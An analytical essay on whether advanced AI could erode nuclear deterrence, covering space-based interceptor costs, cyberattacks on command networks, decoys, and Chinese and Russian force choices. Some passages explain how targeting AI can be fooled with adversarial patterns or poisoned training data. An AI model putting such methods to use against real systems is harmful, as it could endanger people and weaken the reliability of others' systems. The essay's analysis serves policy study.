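Space-based interceptors are the most expensive part of Golden Dome, the missile defense that the Trump administration proposed in 2025. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system of this kind would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with the program's own figure of $185 billion. About 60 percent of the CBO's total would pay for 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based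 Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The CBO also said the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

In his earlier essay, Pimpale estimates that stopping ten missiles fired from one place would take far more interceptors than the CBO does, 100,000, but at a much lower total cost of about $20 billion. Half of this is for the interceptors, at $100,000 each, and half is for launching them.

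The CBO's figures imply a price of about $23 million per satellite, more than 100 times Pimpale's figure of $200,000 including launch. Satellites account for 60 percent of the CBO's 20-year total of $1.2 trillion, or $720 billion. Drag from the upper atmosphere brings them down within about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so that sum covers roughly four sets, or 31,000 satellites.

Neither number is an estimate for the real system. Hussein (2026) notes that the CBO described its study as "one illustrative approach", and Golden Dome's design is still largely secret. The constellation does not exist yet, though Scoles reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that companies are competing to build it. Still, the gap between the two numbers shows how much AI would have to achieve for Pimpale's argument to hold. Cheaper rockets would narrow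 the gap only slightly, because most of the cost comes from the interceptors, according to analysts quoted by Albon (2025) in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*.

The number of satellites needed is just as uncertain. The CBO's figures imply 780 per missile. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600. Pimpale assumes 10,000. If a surviving submarine fired all 16 of its missiles at once, the three estimates would require about 12,000, 26,000 and 160,000 satellites. The requirement may be somewhat lower because a submarine fires about one missile a minute, which gives more satellites time to come within range.

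### Could a cyberattack stop the order to retaliate?

An attacker gains time if it can slow a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn the rival's leaders and carry their orders. To launch under attack, a state has to detect the incoming missiles, send the data to its leaders, decide, transmit the order and get its own missiles clear of their silos. A long enough delay at any step would leave those missiles in the ground when the warheads arrive.

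Fearon points out, however, that damage to a command network would be only temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner restored control. Submarines that have been cut off may also still fire. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, which may include a nuclear response. Pimpale himself thinks a state with enough buried cables to its silos could probably still get an order through.

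Winter-Levy names three obstacles to a cyberattack on NC3. First, these networks are probably the best protected a state has, and they run different software on different channels. The American one has more than 150 separate systems. Second, the attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the owner noticed, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Third, the attacker cannot test its malicious software on the real network. It has to build a model of the network from what it has learned, and the model may be wrong.

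AI systems became far better at finding software flaws in 2026. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration. Much of the software in NC3 was written long before such tools existed, so it almost certainly contains flaws that a current model could find if it had the code. States should therefore be less confident that a system is secure just because nobody has broken it yet.

But most of the flaws that AI has found are in software that researchers can copy, run and break as often as they like. An attacker may have no copy of a rival's launch-control software. It also needs a way in, because the most sensitive military networks are air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to the internet. Air gaps can fail, as they did when the Stuxnet program got into isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site and damaged equipment there. Stuxnet could work over months, however, while an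 attack on NC3 would have to succeed on its first use, within a few chosen minutes.

The AI tools are more directly useful to an attacker where military systems contain commercial software or components that it can buy and study. They also help the system's owner, which has the full code and can search it legally and openly. But the owner may be slow to fix the flaws it finds, because any change to a nuclear system needs careful testing. A state with weaker AI would also miss flaws that a rival with stronger AI could find. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will favor attack or defense in cyberspace.

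Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but could use such flaws to confuse its operators, delay them or make them doubt what they see. Doubt could also hold back the attacker. Fearon notes that when both sides are good at breaking into networks, neither can be sure that its own complicated operation will work as planned.

### Why second strikes might stay secure

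Winter-Levy and Lalwani base much of their argument on redundancy. States keep several kinds of nuclear forces because each has different weaknesses. Better sonar, for example, would not help an attacker find a missile truck hidden under a bridge. The attacker would need breakthroughs against all of these forces at once, because the defender could still retaliate if any one of them survived.

They also expect rivals to respond, often with simple measures that don't require advanced AI. A state can hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Fearon adds that a commander can choose among routes by flipping a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result because it would lack the necessary information. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, one of his colleagues has suggested,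 states could move their missile submarines into lakes, such as Superior for the United States, Baikal for Russia and Qinghai for China.

A state that faced a near-perfect missile defense could try to deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as underwater drones or small devices smuggled into its rival's territory ahead of time. Fearon mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, which used drones that Ukraine had smuggled deep into Russia. An AI might be able to detect such smuggling, but the leading state would need to be confident that it had detected every case.

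That confidence is probably the hardest thing for AI to provide. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had also identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear explosions on that basis. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not accept such an attack.

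Their argument depends on rivals noticing the danger and responding in time, which the Soviet Union was slow to do when the US Navy was trailing its submarines. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, a rival's forces could be exposed for a time. He still thinks armed forces would need much longer to test the new capabilities and learn to use them, and that some technical problems would remain. But he and Lalwani want governments to prepare for this case even if they consider it unlikely.

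### Why a leader might be able to afford it

Pimpale lists six things a successful attacker must do: prevent launch under attack, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept what is left, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting all of them was too expensive, not because any was physically impossible.

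He compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it, a measure called the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defense wins. The rival could build more weapons, but each would cost more to build than the leader would pay to stop it.

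Pimpale expects AI to lower prices by doing engineering and office work. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price reflects design and testing, spread over a small number of sales. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went on production, including materials, assembly and launches.

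These accounts do not support the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of that is possible, because the prices of bought components include engineering costs. But Pimpale says that his forecast does not require better robots, and without them it is hard to see where the rest of the saving would come from. For an order of 100,000 identical interceptors, research would already be a small part of the price, and a rival with good factories could also get the savings from mass production.

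His figures for space-based interceptors also give an unfavorable cost-exchange ratio. If $20 billion buys protection against ten missiles fired together from one area, each additional missile costs the leader $2 billion to counter, far more than any missile costs to build. Cheap interceptors help the leader most when its first strike is already close to perfect, since it only has to intercept the surviving missiles. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival must build 100 more to have one more survivor on average, and the leader comes out ahead as long as those missiles cost more than $20 million each. If the strike destroys only 90 percent, they would have to cost more than $200 million each.

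Money may not solve every item on the list. To find submarines, Pimpale relies largely on satellites that would detect wakes with radar or look through the water with lasers. AI could make these satellites cheaper, but a slow, deep submarine would still leave no visible wake. Published research on submarine detection gives little support to the idea that price is the main obstacle.

### Would the rival have time to respond?

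In an earlier essay, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, including three to five years for the missile defense. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing. He suggests that it might, because better AI helps its owner improve AI faster and because governments may start to guard the secrets that now leak between companies.

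The design work may be finished before Pimpale's date, since by the end of 2026 the best models can do a full day's programming without help. The hardware would take longer. Launching 100,000 interceptors of one ton each would take 1,000 flights by a rocket that carries 100 tons, and the leader would have to repeat this about every five years as the interceptors fell out of orbit. Pimpale acknowledges that mass production is the biggest technical uncertainty in his forecast, because much of the knowledge it requires exists only in the heads of experienced workers.

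Rivals can greatly expand their arsenals in that time. According to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale, China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 without a lead in AI. If a rival likewise tripled the 300 weapons in the table to 900, an attacker with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon would have a 41 percent chance of destroying them all, down from 74 percent. Building new submarines would be slower, and Pimpale thinks it would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI.

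Secrecy would help the attacker but is hard to combine with missile defense. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because most mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. But he concedes that nobody could disguise a huge constellation of interceptors. A rival that saw one being deployed would have good reason to disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and prepare to launch sooner. The leader would then lose the easy targets that made a surprise attack attractive. Pimpale suggests that the leader could instead build openly and use its advantage as a threat, but this gives the rival the most time to respond.

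Other preparations, such as cyber operations, are easier to hide. Winter-Levy points out that rivals may not notice if the United States becomes much better at analyzing the intelligence it already collects, because nothing new appears in orbit or at sea. Hidden improvements like these seem more likely to catch a rival unprepared, but they would not provide the interceptors needed to stop missiles that survive a first strike.

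A rival could also try to slow down the leader's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat is not credible. Pimpale thinks sabotage could work only before the leader has trained the AI systems it needs.

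*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a short forum essay, goes further than Pimpale. It argues that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a state without a comparable AI industry, and that the state could not use that time to avoid eventually losing its power. This may be true if the lead keeps growing indefinitely. But if the state can close the gap in a few years, its deterrent only needs to buy enough time for it to catch up.

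### How RAND's view of advanced AI changed

In 2018, Geist and Lohn judged superintelligence to be of "limited relevance" to their study of AI and nuclear war, but Geist later took up the question. According to Fearon, Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a disarming strike reliable. Geist bases this on results in theoretical computer science about problems that stay out of reach however powerful the machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Such results usually concern guaranteed solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might do quite well with good approximations. But the argument does apply to an attacker that insists on certainty.

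Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. In a chapter for a volume commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, Fearon concludes that AGI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to produce either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defense. A state with far stronger AI and a far larger economy would therefore still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely. He compares this with North Korea, which deters invasion although its enemies have far larger economies. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

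The other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume focus more on the race itself. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know how far their rivals have progressed. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, distinguishes between what AGI can do and what leaders believe it can do. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike will remain infeasible, but a government could still act out of fear of one.

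Frelinger and Mueller (2026) then developed a policy from this concern in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering the new military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce, rather than stake its security on reaching AGI first. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable because each superpower made sure it could survive a first strike. Their summary applies that lesson to AI and proposes no change to nuclear forces. A state that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

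## Why might a capability that barely works be enough to cause danger?

A government that fears a disarming strike will act on that fear whether or not the strike could succeed. Geist and Lohn's central claim in their 2018 study is that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. A system for tracking mobile launchers becomes destabilizing once the launchers' owner believes it might work.

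Cold War submarine tracking offers some support for the idea that the danger depends on what a state believes about its own vulnerability. American forces trailed Soviet missile submarines for years while Soviet leaders apparently thought the boats were safe. Because those leaders did not know about the tracking, it gave them no reason to fire early. They would have had a reason if they had believed the boats were exposed, even if that belief was false.

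Geist and Lohn also suggest that a nearly effective capability "might be even more dangerous than one that already works." One reason is that neither side can tell what would happen if the capability were used. The attacker may overrate it. In Ellsberg's model, a government that wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival lowers its threshold for striking from 0.9 to 0.3, as it would if it were right, but it then suffers a loss of 90 instead of 30. The defender may also overrate the capability and put its forces on a hair trigger unnecessarily. Still, a government with a working system may also be tempted to strike, so it is unclear which kind of system is more dangerous.

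States have little reason to correct a rival's exaggerated fears. As Geist and Lohn point out, a government that thinks its weapons might be exposed may back down in a crisis before a shot is fired. That makes the capability attractive even to a state that would never use it and doubts that it works. They cite missile defense as a precedent for a technology that can drive an arms race even if it is not viable.

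### Three workshops and three camps

RAND held the study's three workshops in May and June 2017. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They discussed how AI might matter in four imagined futures. In one, New START collapses and Russia gains a large lead in nuclear arms. In another, China catches up with both Russia and the United States.

The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed. It thought that nearly all learning software can be fooled and that states would use this to hide their launchers.

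The third workshop, near Washington, brought together 15 people, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. When asked how they would protect American forces from such a system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI. They reached no consensus on the AI researchers' ideas about fooling it, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details.

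Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

- "Complacents" think the data are too poor and the decoys too confusing even for advanced AI, so the nuclear balance will hardly change.
- "Alarmists" think AI will expose nuclear forces, or that rivals will believe it does and respond by striking first or building more weapons.
- "Subversionists" think the outcome depends on how easily an enemy can trick the AI. A state that trusts its tricks can stop worrying about its launchers. But a state that thinks it can trick its rival's warning system may be more willing to attack.

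Workshops like these are good at finding mechanisms that one profession knows about and another has missed, but they can't show how likely any outcome is. RAND chose the participants, and Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the engineers among them were probably more interested in AI safety than most, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented.

A bigger problem is that the central claim is about what Russian and Chinese leaders fear, and American specialists can only guess at that. To support it, Geist and Lohn rely on other evidence, mainly a heated debate in the Russian military press about how vulnerable the country's forces are. They say Russian analysts tend to assume that present and future American capabilities pose a dire threat. This is better evidence of fear than the workshops, but it does not show what the Kremlin believes.

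### Fooling the hunter

Decoys are an old way to counter better search methods. Suppose an attacker's software correctly flags 99 of 100 launchers and mistakes only ten ordinary trucks for launchers. About 91 percent of the targets it flags are real. If the defender deploys 300 decoys and half of them fool the software, the attacker has 259 targets instead of 109, and only 38 percent are real. Since each moving target may need a dozen or more warheads, the added targets could make a disarming strike infeasible.

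China's armed forces already train to deceive an enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side, helped by AI targeting, seemed to destroy the other's artillery. It had actually fired at dummy guns and faked signatures, which gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units. Because this was a staged exercise with artillery, it is weak evidence of how well nuclear launchers would hide.

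A decoy has to look real to every sensor. A Chinese company advertises full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and Chinese military writers describe coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, and even its engine vibration. A cheap dummy may look real in camera images but not on radar, and one that never moves may be recognizable as a fake after a few days.

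Tunnels hide launchers completely. Satellite images of a Chinese missile training base show two drive-through tunnels large enough for mobile launchers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is building more underground silos for its ballistic missiles*. But a tunnel's entrances don't move, so an attacker can watch them or try to collapse them.

Jamming interferes with sensors and the links between them. Chinese planners also want to flood an opponent's computers with so much electromagnetic clutter that processing it slows decisions. The US Army is working on similar equipment. Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes an American general on decoys and obfuscators that "raise the noise floor" around friendly forces. However, jamming is hard to hide, so the attacker can infer from it that something in the area is worth protecting.

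Other methods exploit the way software learns. Researchers have shown that they can make a recognition program label a picture as whatever they like by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Geist and Lohn note that this can work without access to the program. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) gives the example of painting a vehicle in a misleading way before someone photographs it. Disguising a real launcher this way is harder than altering a digital image, because the pattern has to work from many angles and in different weather, and an attacker with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings.

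An adversary can also poison the data used to train a system, before the system is put to use. An insider or hacker could swap the data, or a state could plant false examples in public sources that a rival is likely to collect. A state could also mislead a rival's system through its own behavior, for instance by driving launchers along certain routes for years and avoiding those routes in a war. The state searching for the launchers can defend itself against poisoning. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* lists checks on where data come from, software that looks for anomalies, and training on deliberately deceptive examples.

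The defender's one clear advantage is that it knows where its launchers are and can test its disguises on its own sensors and software. But it can't test them on the rival's, and the rival won't tell it whether they worked.

### Does deception restore stability?

Geist has since become the best-known advocate of the view that AI will help the side that hides. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that deception may be AI's most important military use. They pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves through the competition. The method is famous for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but a military could adapt it to fake the radar or radio signature of a missile unit. Geist and Blumenthal called automated systems for planning such deceptions "fog of war machines".

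In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist explains why he thinks better computers will not clear the fog of war. American commanders have promised near-total knowledge of the battlefield since at least the 1990s, and they have repeatedly failed to achieve it. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, separates two arguments.

A report of a launcher can be unreliable because it may come from a faulty sensor or an enemy trick. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and that theory has to come from outside the doubtful data. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and if the theory is wrong, the software will be wrong however powerful it is.

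Geist's other argument is about the amount of computation, which can grow quickly. In a simplified example, a satellite photographs ten identical trucks and photographs them again an hour later. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A third picture raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. Software does not have to try them all. For two pictures, a fast method always finds the best match, but for three or more, no known method is fast in every case.

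Lin points out that ordinary cases may be much easier than the worst one. Most of the 13 trillion histories, for instance, are absurd because they require trucks to cross mountains. But in a nuclear attack the enemy is trying to create the worst case, and if an approximate answer leaves out five launchers, several cities may be lost.

Lin's strongest point in Geist's favor is that states have countered new defenses before. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began jamming it and flying low, and when missile defenses appeared, missile builders added multiple warheads and decoys. He finds it absurd to suppose that states would do nothing while a rival learned to find their submarines and launchers.

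Deception is more likely to prevent war when it leaves the attacker uncertain than when it makes the attacker sure of something false. An attacker that is sure it has found all 100 launchers, when 60 of them are inflatable decoys, may strike. The decoys then save the real launchers but fail to prevent the war. Geist and Blumenthal also describe deception that increases ambiguity by filling the sensors with data that neither people nor machines can interpret. An attacker that knows it can't tell what it is looking at has good reason not to attack. Decoys therefore deter better if the rival knows they exist.

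Geist's later idea of "engineered multistability" is of this second kind. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes a state arranging its forces so that the same evidence supports several reasonable interpretations and its rival cannot confirm any of them. States would seek safety by undermining each other's understanding of the world. According to the review, the book offers no specific policies for managing crises or controlling arms in such a world.

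That omission is serious because deception also hides things that rivals need to see. Arms control requires each side to count the other's weapons, and a state that wants to show it is not preparing an attack needs its rival to trust what the rival's own sensors show. Geist and Blumenthal themselves expected "a more jittery world", in which even sincere efforts at openness would look like possible tricks. Deception can also hide an attack. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) gives the example of Ukrainian drones that reached Russian bases inside ordinary trucks. Deception can also misdirect weapons. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) asks who is legally responsible if false signals lead an enemy to hit civilians. That question would be much graver if false signals of a launcher near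 a city led to a nuclear strike.

Geist calls his conclusion "tempered" optimism, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* interprets him as saying the fog of war may allow nuclear deterrence to hold. That seems right for a deliberate disarming strike, because the attacker would need to be confident of success, and good deception would destroy that confidence. It is less reassuring about wars that begin through fear, because the defender still does not know whether its decoys work, and each side knows the other is hiding something.

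The United States and China are both getting advice to invest in deception. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, recommend in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. The more the United States hides about its own forces, the more China and Russia will have to guess about what the United States can find.

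### Changing the force instead

A government that does not trust its decoys can build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner, scatter them or let more people fire them.

More warheads help only if the enemy has to destroy them separately. A missile with ten warheads in one silo is a tempting target because an attacker can use two warheads to destroy ten. Geist and Lohn note that Western strategists usually consider such missiles destabilizing, both for this reason and because the missiles are well suited to a first strike. Adding launchers is safer than adding warheads to each launcher, but it costs more and takes years.

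Launch under attack is quicker to adopt because it mainly requires good warning and rehearsed procedures, but it leaves only a few minutes to recognize a false alarm.

Dispersal moves launchers out of bases that the enemy has already mapped, but it also takes nuclear weapons away from the places where they are easiest to guard. A rival that sees the launchers leave may not be able to tell whether the move is a precaution or preparation for an attack. If that rival can strike launchers only while its own weapons are close by, it may have just minutes to act, which puts both sides under pressure.

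A government that fears losing its leaders or its communications can also authorize local commanders to fire if they lose contact. Horowitz thinks fear of a very fast conventional war could lead states to do the same. The danger grows with the number of commanders who have this authority. If 20 commanders each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 2 percent.

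### Did fear drive Russia's choices?

Geist and Lohn's most extreme example of a state reacting to fear is Status-6, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. They also cite the Sarmat, a heavy, silo-based missile of a type Russia had planned to give up under the START II treaty, which never took effect. They think progress in AI contributed to this reversal.

AI does not explain the Sarmat very well, because Russia began developing the missile around 2011, before the recent advances in image recognition. Concern about American satellites, accurate weapons and missile defenses was already old by then. Russia also kept building mobile ICBMs, which would make little sense if it had concluded that the United States could find them all.

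Russia may have built the Sarmat missile for other reasons. It needed to replace the SS-18, a Soviet heavy missile built in Ukraine. A large missile can also carry many warheads and decoys past American defenses, which is how Putin presented the Sarmat in 2018. The Russian organizations that design and build missiles also stood to benefit from the contract.

Russian ideas about deterrence may also matter. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) describes Russian "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort to influence opponents in peace and war, with more emphasis on coercion than in Western versions. A huge, heavily advertised missile suits that purpose even if its silo is vulnerable. Zatsepina analyzes doctrine and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI.

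Russia may not be relying only on launching the Sarmat under attack. Geist and Lohn report that the missile's silos are supposed to have an active defense called Mozyr, which would make incoming warheads explode slightly too far away to destroy the missile. A state certain of launching in time would not need this. Russia may want both options, or may not trust either. Fear for its retaliatory forces is a plausible part of the explanation, but the specific link to AI is weak.

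### Why did China build silos in the desert?

In 2021, satellite images revealed more than 200 new missile silos across two sites in Gansu and Xinjiang (Zhao 2021, *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?*). China had about 20 active silos before that.

The first reason for fear is that China's arsenal was small. In *China's New Missile Silos*, Kulacki (2021) recalls that Chinese participants at his first arms control conference in China, 19 years earlier, asked whether the United States would treat their country like "a small Russia or a large North Korea". They wanted to know whether Washington accepted that it could not disarm them. According to The National Interest's *Why Is China Building over a Hundred Nuclear Missile Silos*, Vipin Narang, a nuclear specialist then at MIT, called it "unsurprising and unalarming" that China would try to escape American first-strike pressure.

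But silos are a strange way to protect weapons from accurate missiles. ThePrint, an Indian news site, accepts that China was responding to American counterforce and missile defense, but still finds the choice puzzling. The Diplomat (2021) offers two possible explanations. China may plan to launch on warning, which would mean filling most of the silos and relying on an early-warning system that Russia was reportedly helping it build. Or it may want to give the United States too many targets to hit.

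The second idea could be a shell game, in which China moves a few missiles among many silos. If 20 missiles were hidden in 200 silos, an attacker firing two warheads at each silo would use 400 warheads, or 20 for every missile. With a 90 percent chance of success per warhead, only two silos would survive on average, and both would probably be empty. The game would use up American warheads without guaranteeing that any Chinese missile survived. If China fills most of the silos instead, launch on warning becomes the better explanation.

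Other explanations are unrelated to survival. Hot Air's *A second new nuclear missile base for China, and questions about strategy* (2021), a commentary, mentions India's growing arsenal and the possibility that China wants forces to match its status as a great power. The Strategist's *Why is China ramping up construction of missile silos?* also links the construction to China's desire for a leading international role.

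The Chinese government has not settled the matter. Kristensen and Korda (2021) noted that it had announced nothing about what it was building. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) quotes Tong Zhao's argument that if better American weapons were the main cause, China "had every reason to say so directly" and put pressure on Washington. This is a good objection but not a decisive one, because a government may be reluctant to admit that it thinks its deterrent is weak, and China has long been secretive about its nuclear forces.

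China has kept adding to the complex. Liberty Nation's *China Rapidly Building Missile Launching Pads* quotes a Reuters investigation that found launch pads, bunkers and communications nodes near the silos. These could help China disperse mobile missiles or keep control of its force during an attack, and either purpose would suggest concern about whether the force could survive. So fear of American counterforce probably contributed to China's buildup, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much. None of this evidence separates the effect of AI from the effects of better missiles, sensors and defenses.

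### Overconfidence first, distrust later

Geist and Lohn worry mostly about a rival that overrates a state's AI. Horowitz (2026) considers what happens when a state misjudges its own. His theory has three stages. Early in a technology's life, enthusiasm exceeds performance, and users show automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then bring a "trust gap", in which the technology improves but users still doubt it. With experience, users' trust comes to match the technology's performance, a stage he calls calibration.

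His examples come from other technologies. In 2003, American crews shot at friendly aircraft because they trusted the Patriot system too much to tell friend from foe. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with the same capabilities.

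In the nuclear case, the early stage is the most dangerous. A state might rely on a warning program that is not ready, or take chances in a crisis because it believes its surveillance is better than it is. Participants in the RAND workshops similarly concluded that risk peaks just after AI makes something new possible. Distrust is also risky, since officers may ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust could help guard against automation bias.

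The stages may arrive at different times in different countries. American officers could lose faith in a tracking system while Chinese planners still feared it, and the Americans would have little reason to tell them. The system would then still be destabilizing even though it was useless to the United States.

Horowitz also argues that states sure of their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, because they have less to gain from speed and more to lose from unreliable software. He cites American officials' lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks and Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. If he is right, a tracking system that merely looks effective would lower a rival's confidence in its second strike, and the rival might then automate its own forces in riskier ways.

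The examples fit this theory, but also others. Horowitz himself suggests that autocrats may favor automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and Russia and North Korea are both autocracies. China's second-strike forces were less secure than America's, yet in 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That could count against the theory, or it could mean that China's buildup had already made it more confident in those forces. It is also hard to tell from a public promise what software does inside a command center.

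Horowitz concedes that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim. With only nine nuclear-armed states, simple comparisons will not show much. *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), an overview of the journal issue containing his article, adds that the effects of technology depend on how many nuclear states there are and what kind of leaders they have.

A better test would follow the same country over time. Researchers would need a record of which nuclear tasks it had automated and when, and a measure of its confidence that does not depend on its use of AI, such as internal assessments of how many weapons would survive an attack. If the theory is right, confidence should fall before a country adopts riskier automation, and a state like China should become more cautious as its arsenal grows more secure. Most of these records are secret, so the test may not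 be possible until archives open.

The three stages are easier to study. Researchers could give military staff the same warning software for several years and regularly compare how often they accept its advice with how often the advice is right. Horowitz expects staff to accept it too often at first and too rarely later. Training should reduce both errors, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it.

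War games could test Geist and Lohn's claim about systems that nearly work. Organizers could tell different teams that a rival can find 10, 50, 90 or 99 percent of their launchers, vary how certain that figure is, and record how many teams disperse their forces, delegate authority or prepare to fire on warning. If the claim is right, teams given an uncertain estimate of 90 percent should take more dangerous steps than teams given a certain estimate of 99 percent. The players would ideally include Russian and Chinese officers, since the claim is largely about them.

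## Would automated retaliation or uncrewed nuclear weapons make deterrence safer?

If Horowitz's theory is right, governments that doubt their second-strike capability have the most reason to automate it. One of their main worries is decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces before they can order retaliation. The country's weapons could survive such an attack but never be used. A system that could retaliate without the leaders' orders would remove the attacker's incentive to kill them.

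Ellsberg's model illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a rival would lose 90 if it struck first and suffered retaliation, and 100 if it waited and was struck itself. If killing the leaders has a 70 percent chance of preventing retaliation, the rival's expected loss from striking first falls to 27. Its threshold, the probability of being attacked above which it would do better to strike first, then falls to 0.27. An automatic system that works nine times out of ten when the leaders are dead would raise the threshold to about 0.84.

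This leaves out the chance that the system launches when nobody has attacked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a decapitation attack and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the system launches by mistake. Even if the system deterred every attack, it would make nuclear war ten times as likely. Automation therefore makes most sense for a state that seriously fears decapitation and has no safer way to protect its ability to retaliate.

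### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device, thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Any Soviet leader who ordered an attack would also kill himself and his own population. Kahn wrote that, apart from the risk of coding errors, this seemed to be the ideal deterrent to a direct attack.

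Kahn described the doomsday machine to reject it. According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine fails badly on control because, if deterrence broke down for any reason, it would kill everyone with no chance for a person to intervene. Kahn thought that even a version triggered by leaders instead of a computer would give a few individuals too much power over the world. He also expected rivals to find the machine extremely provocative.

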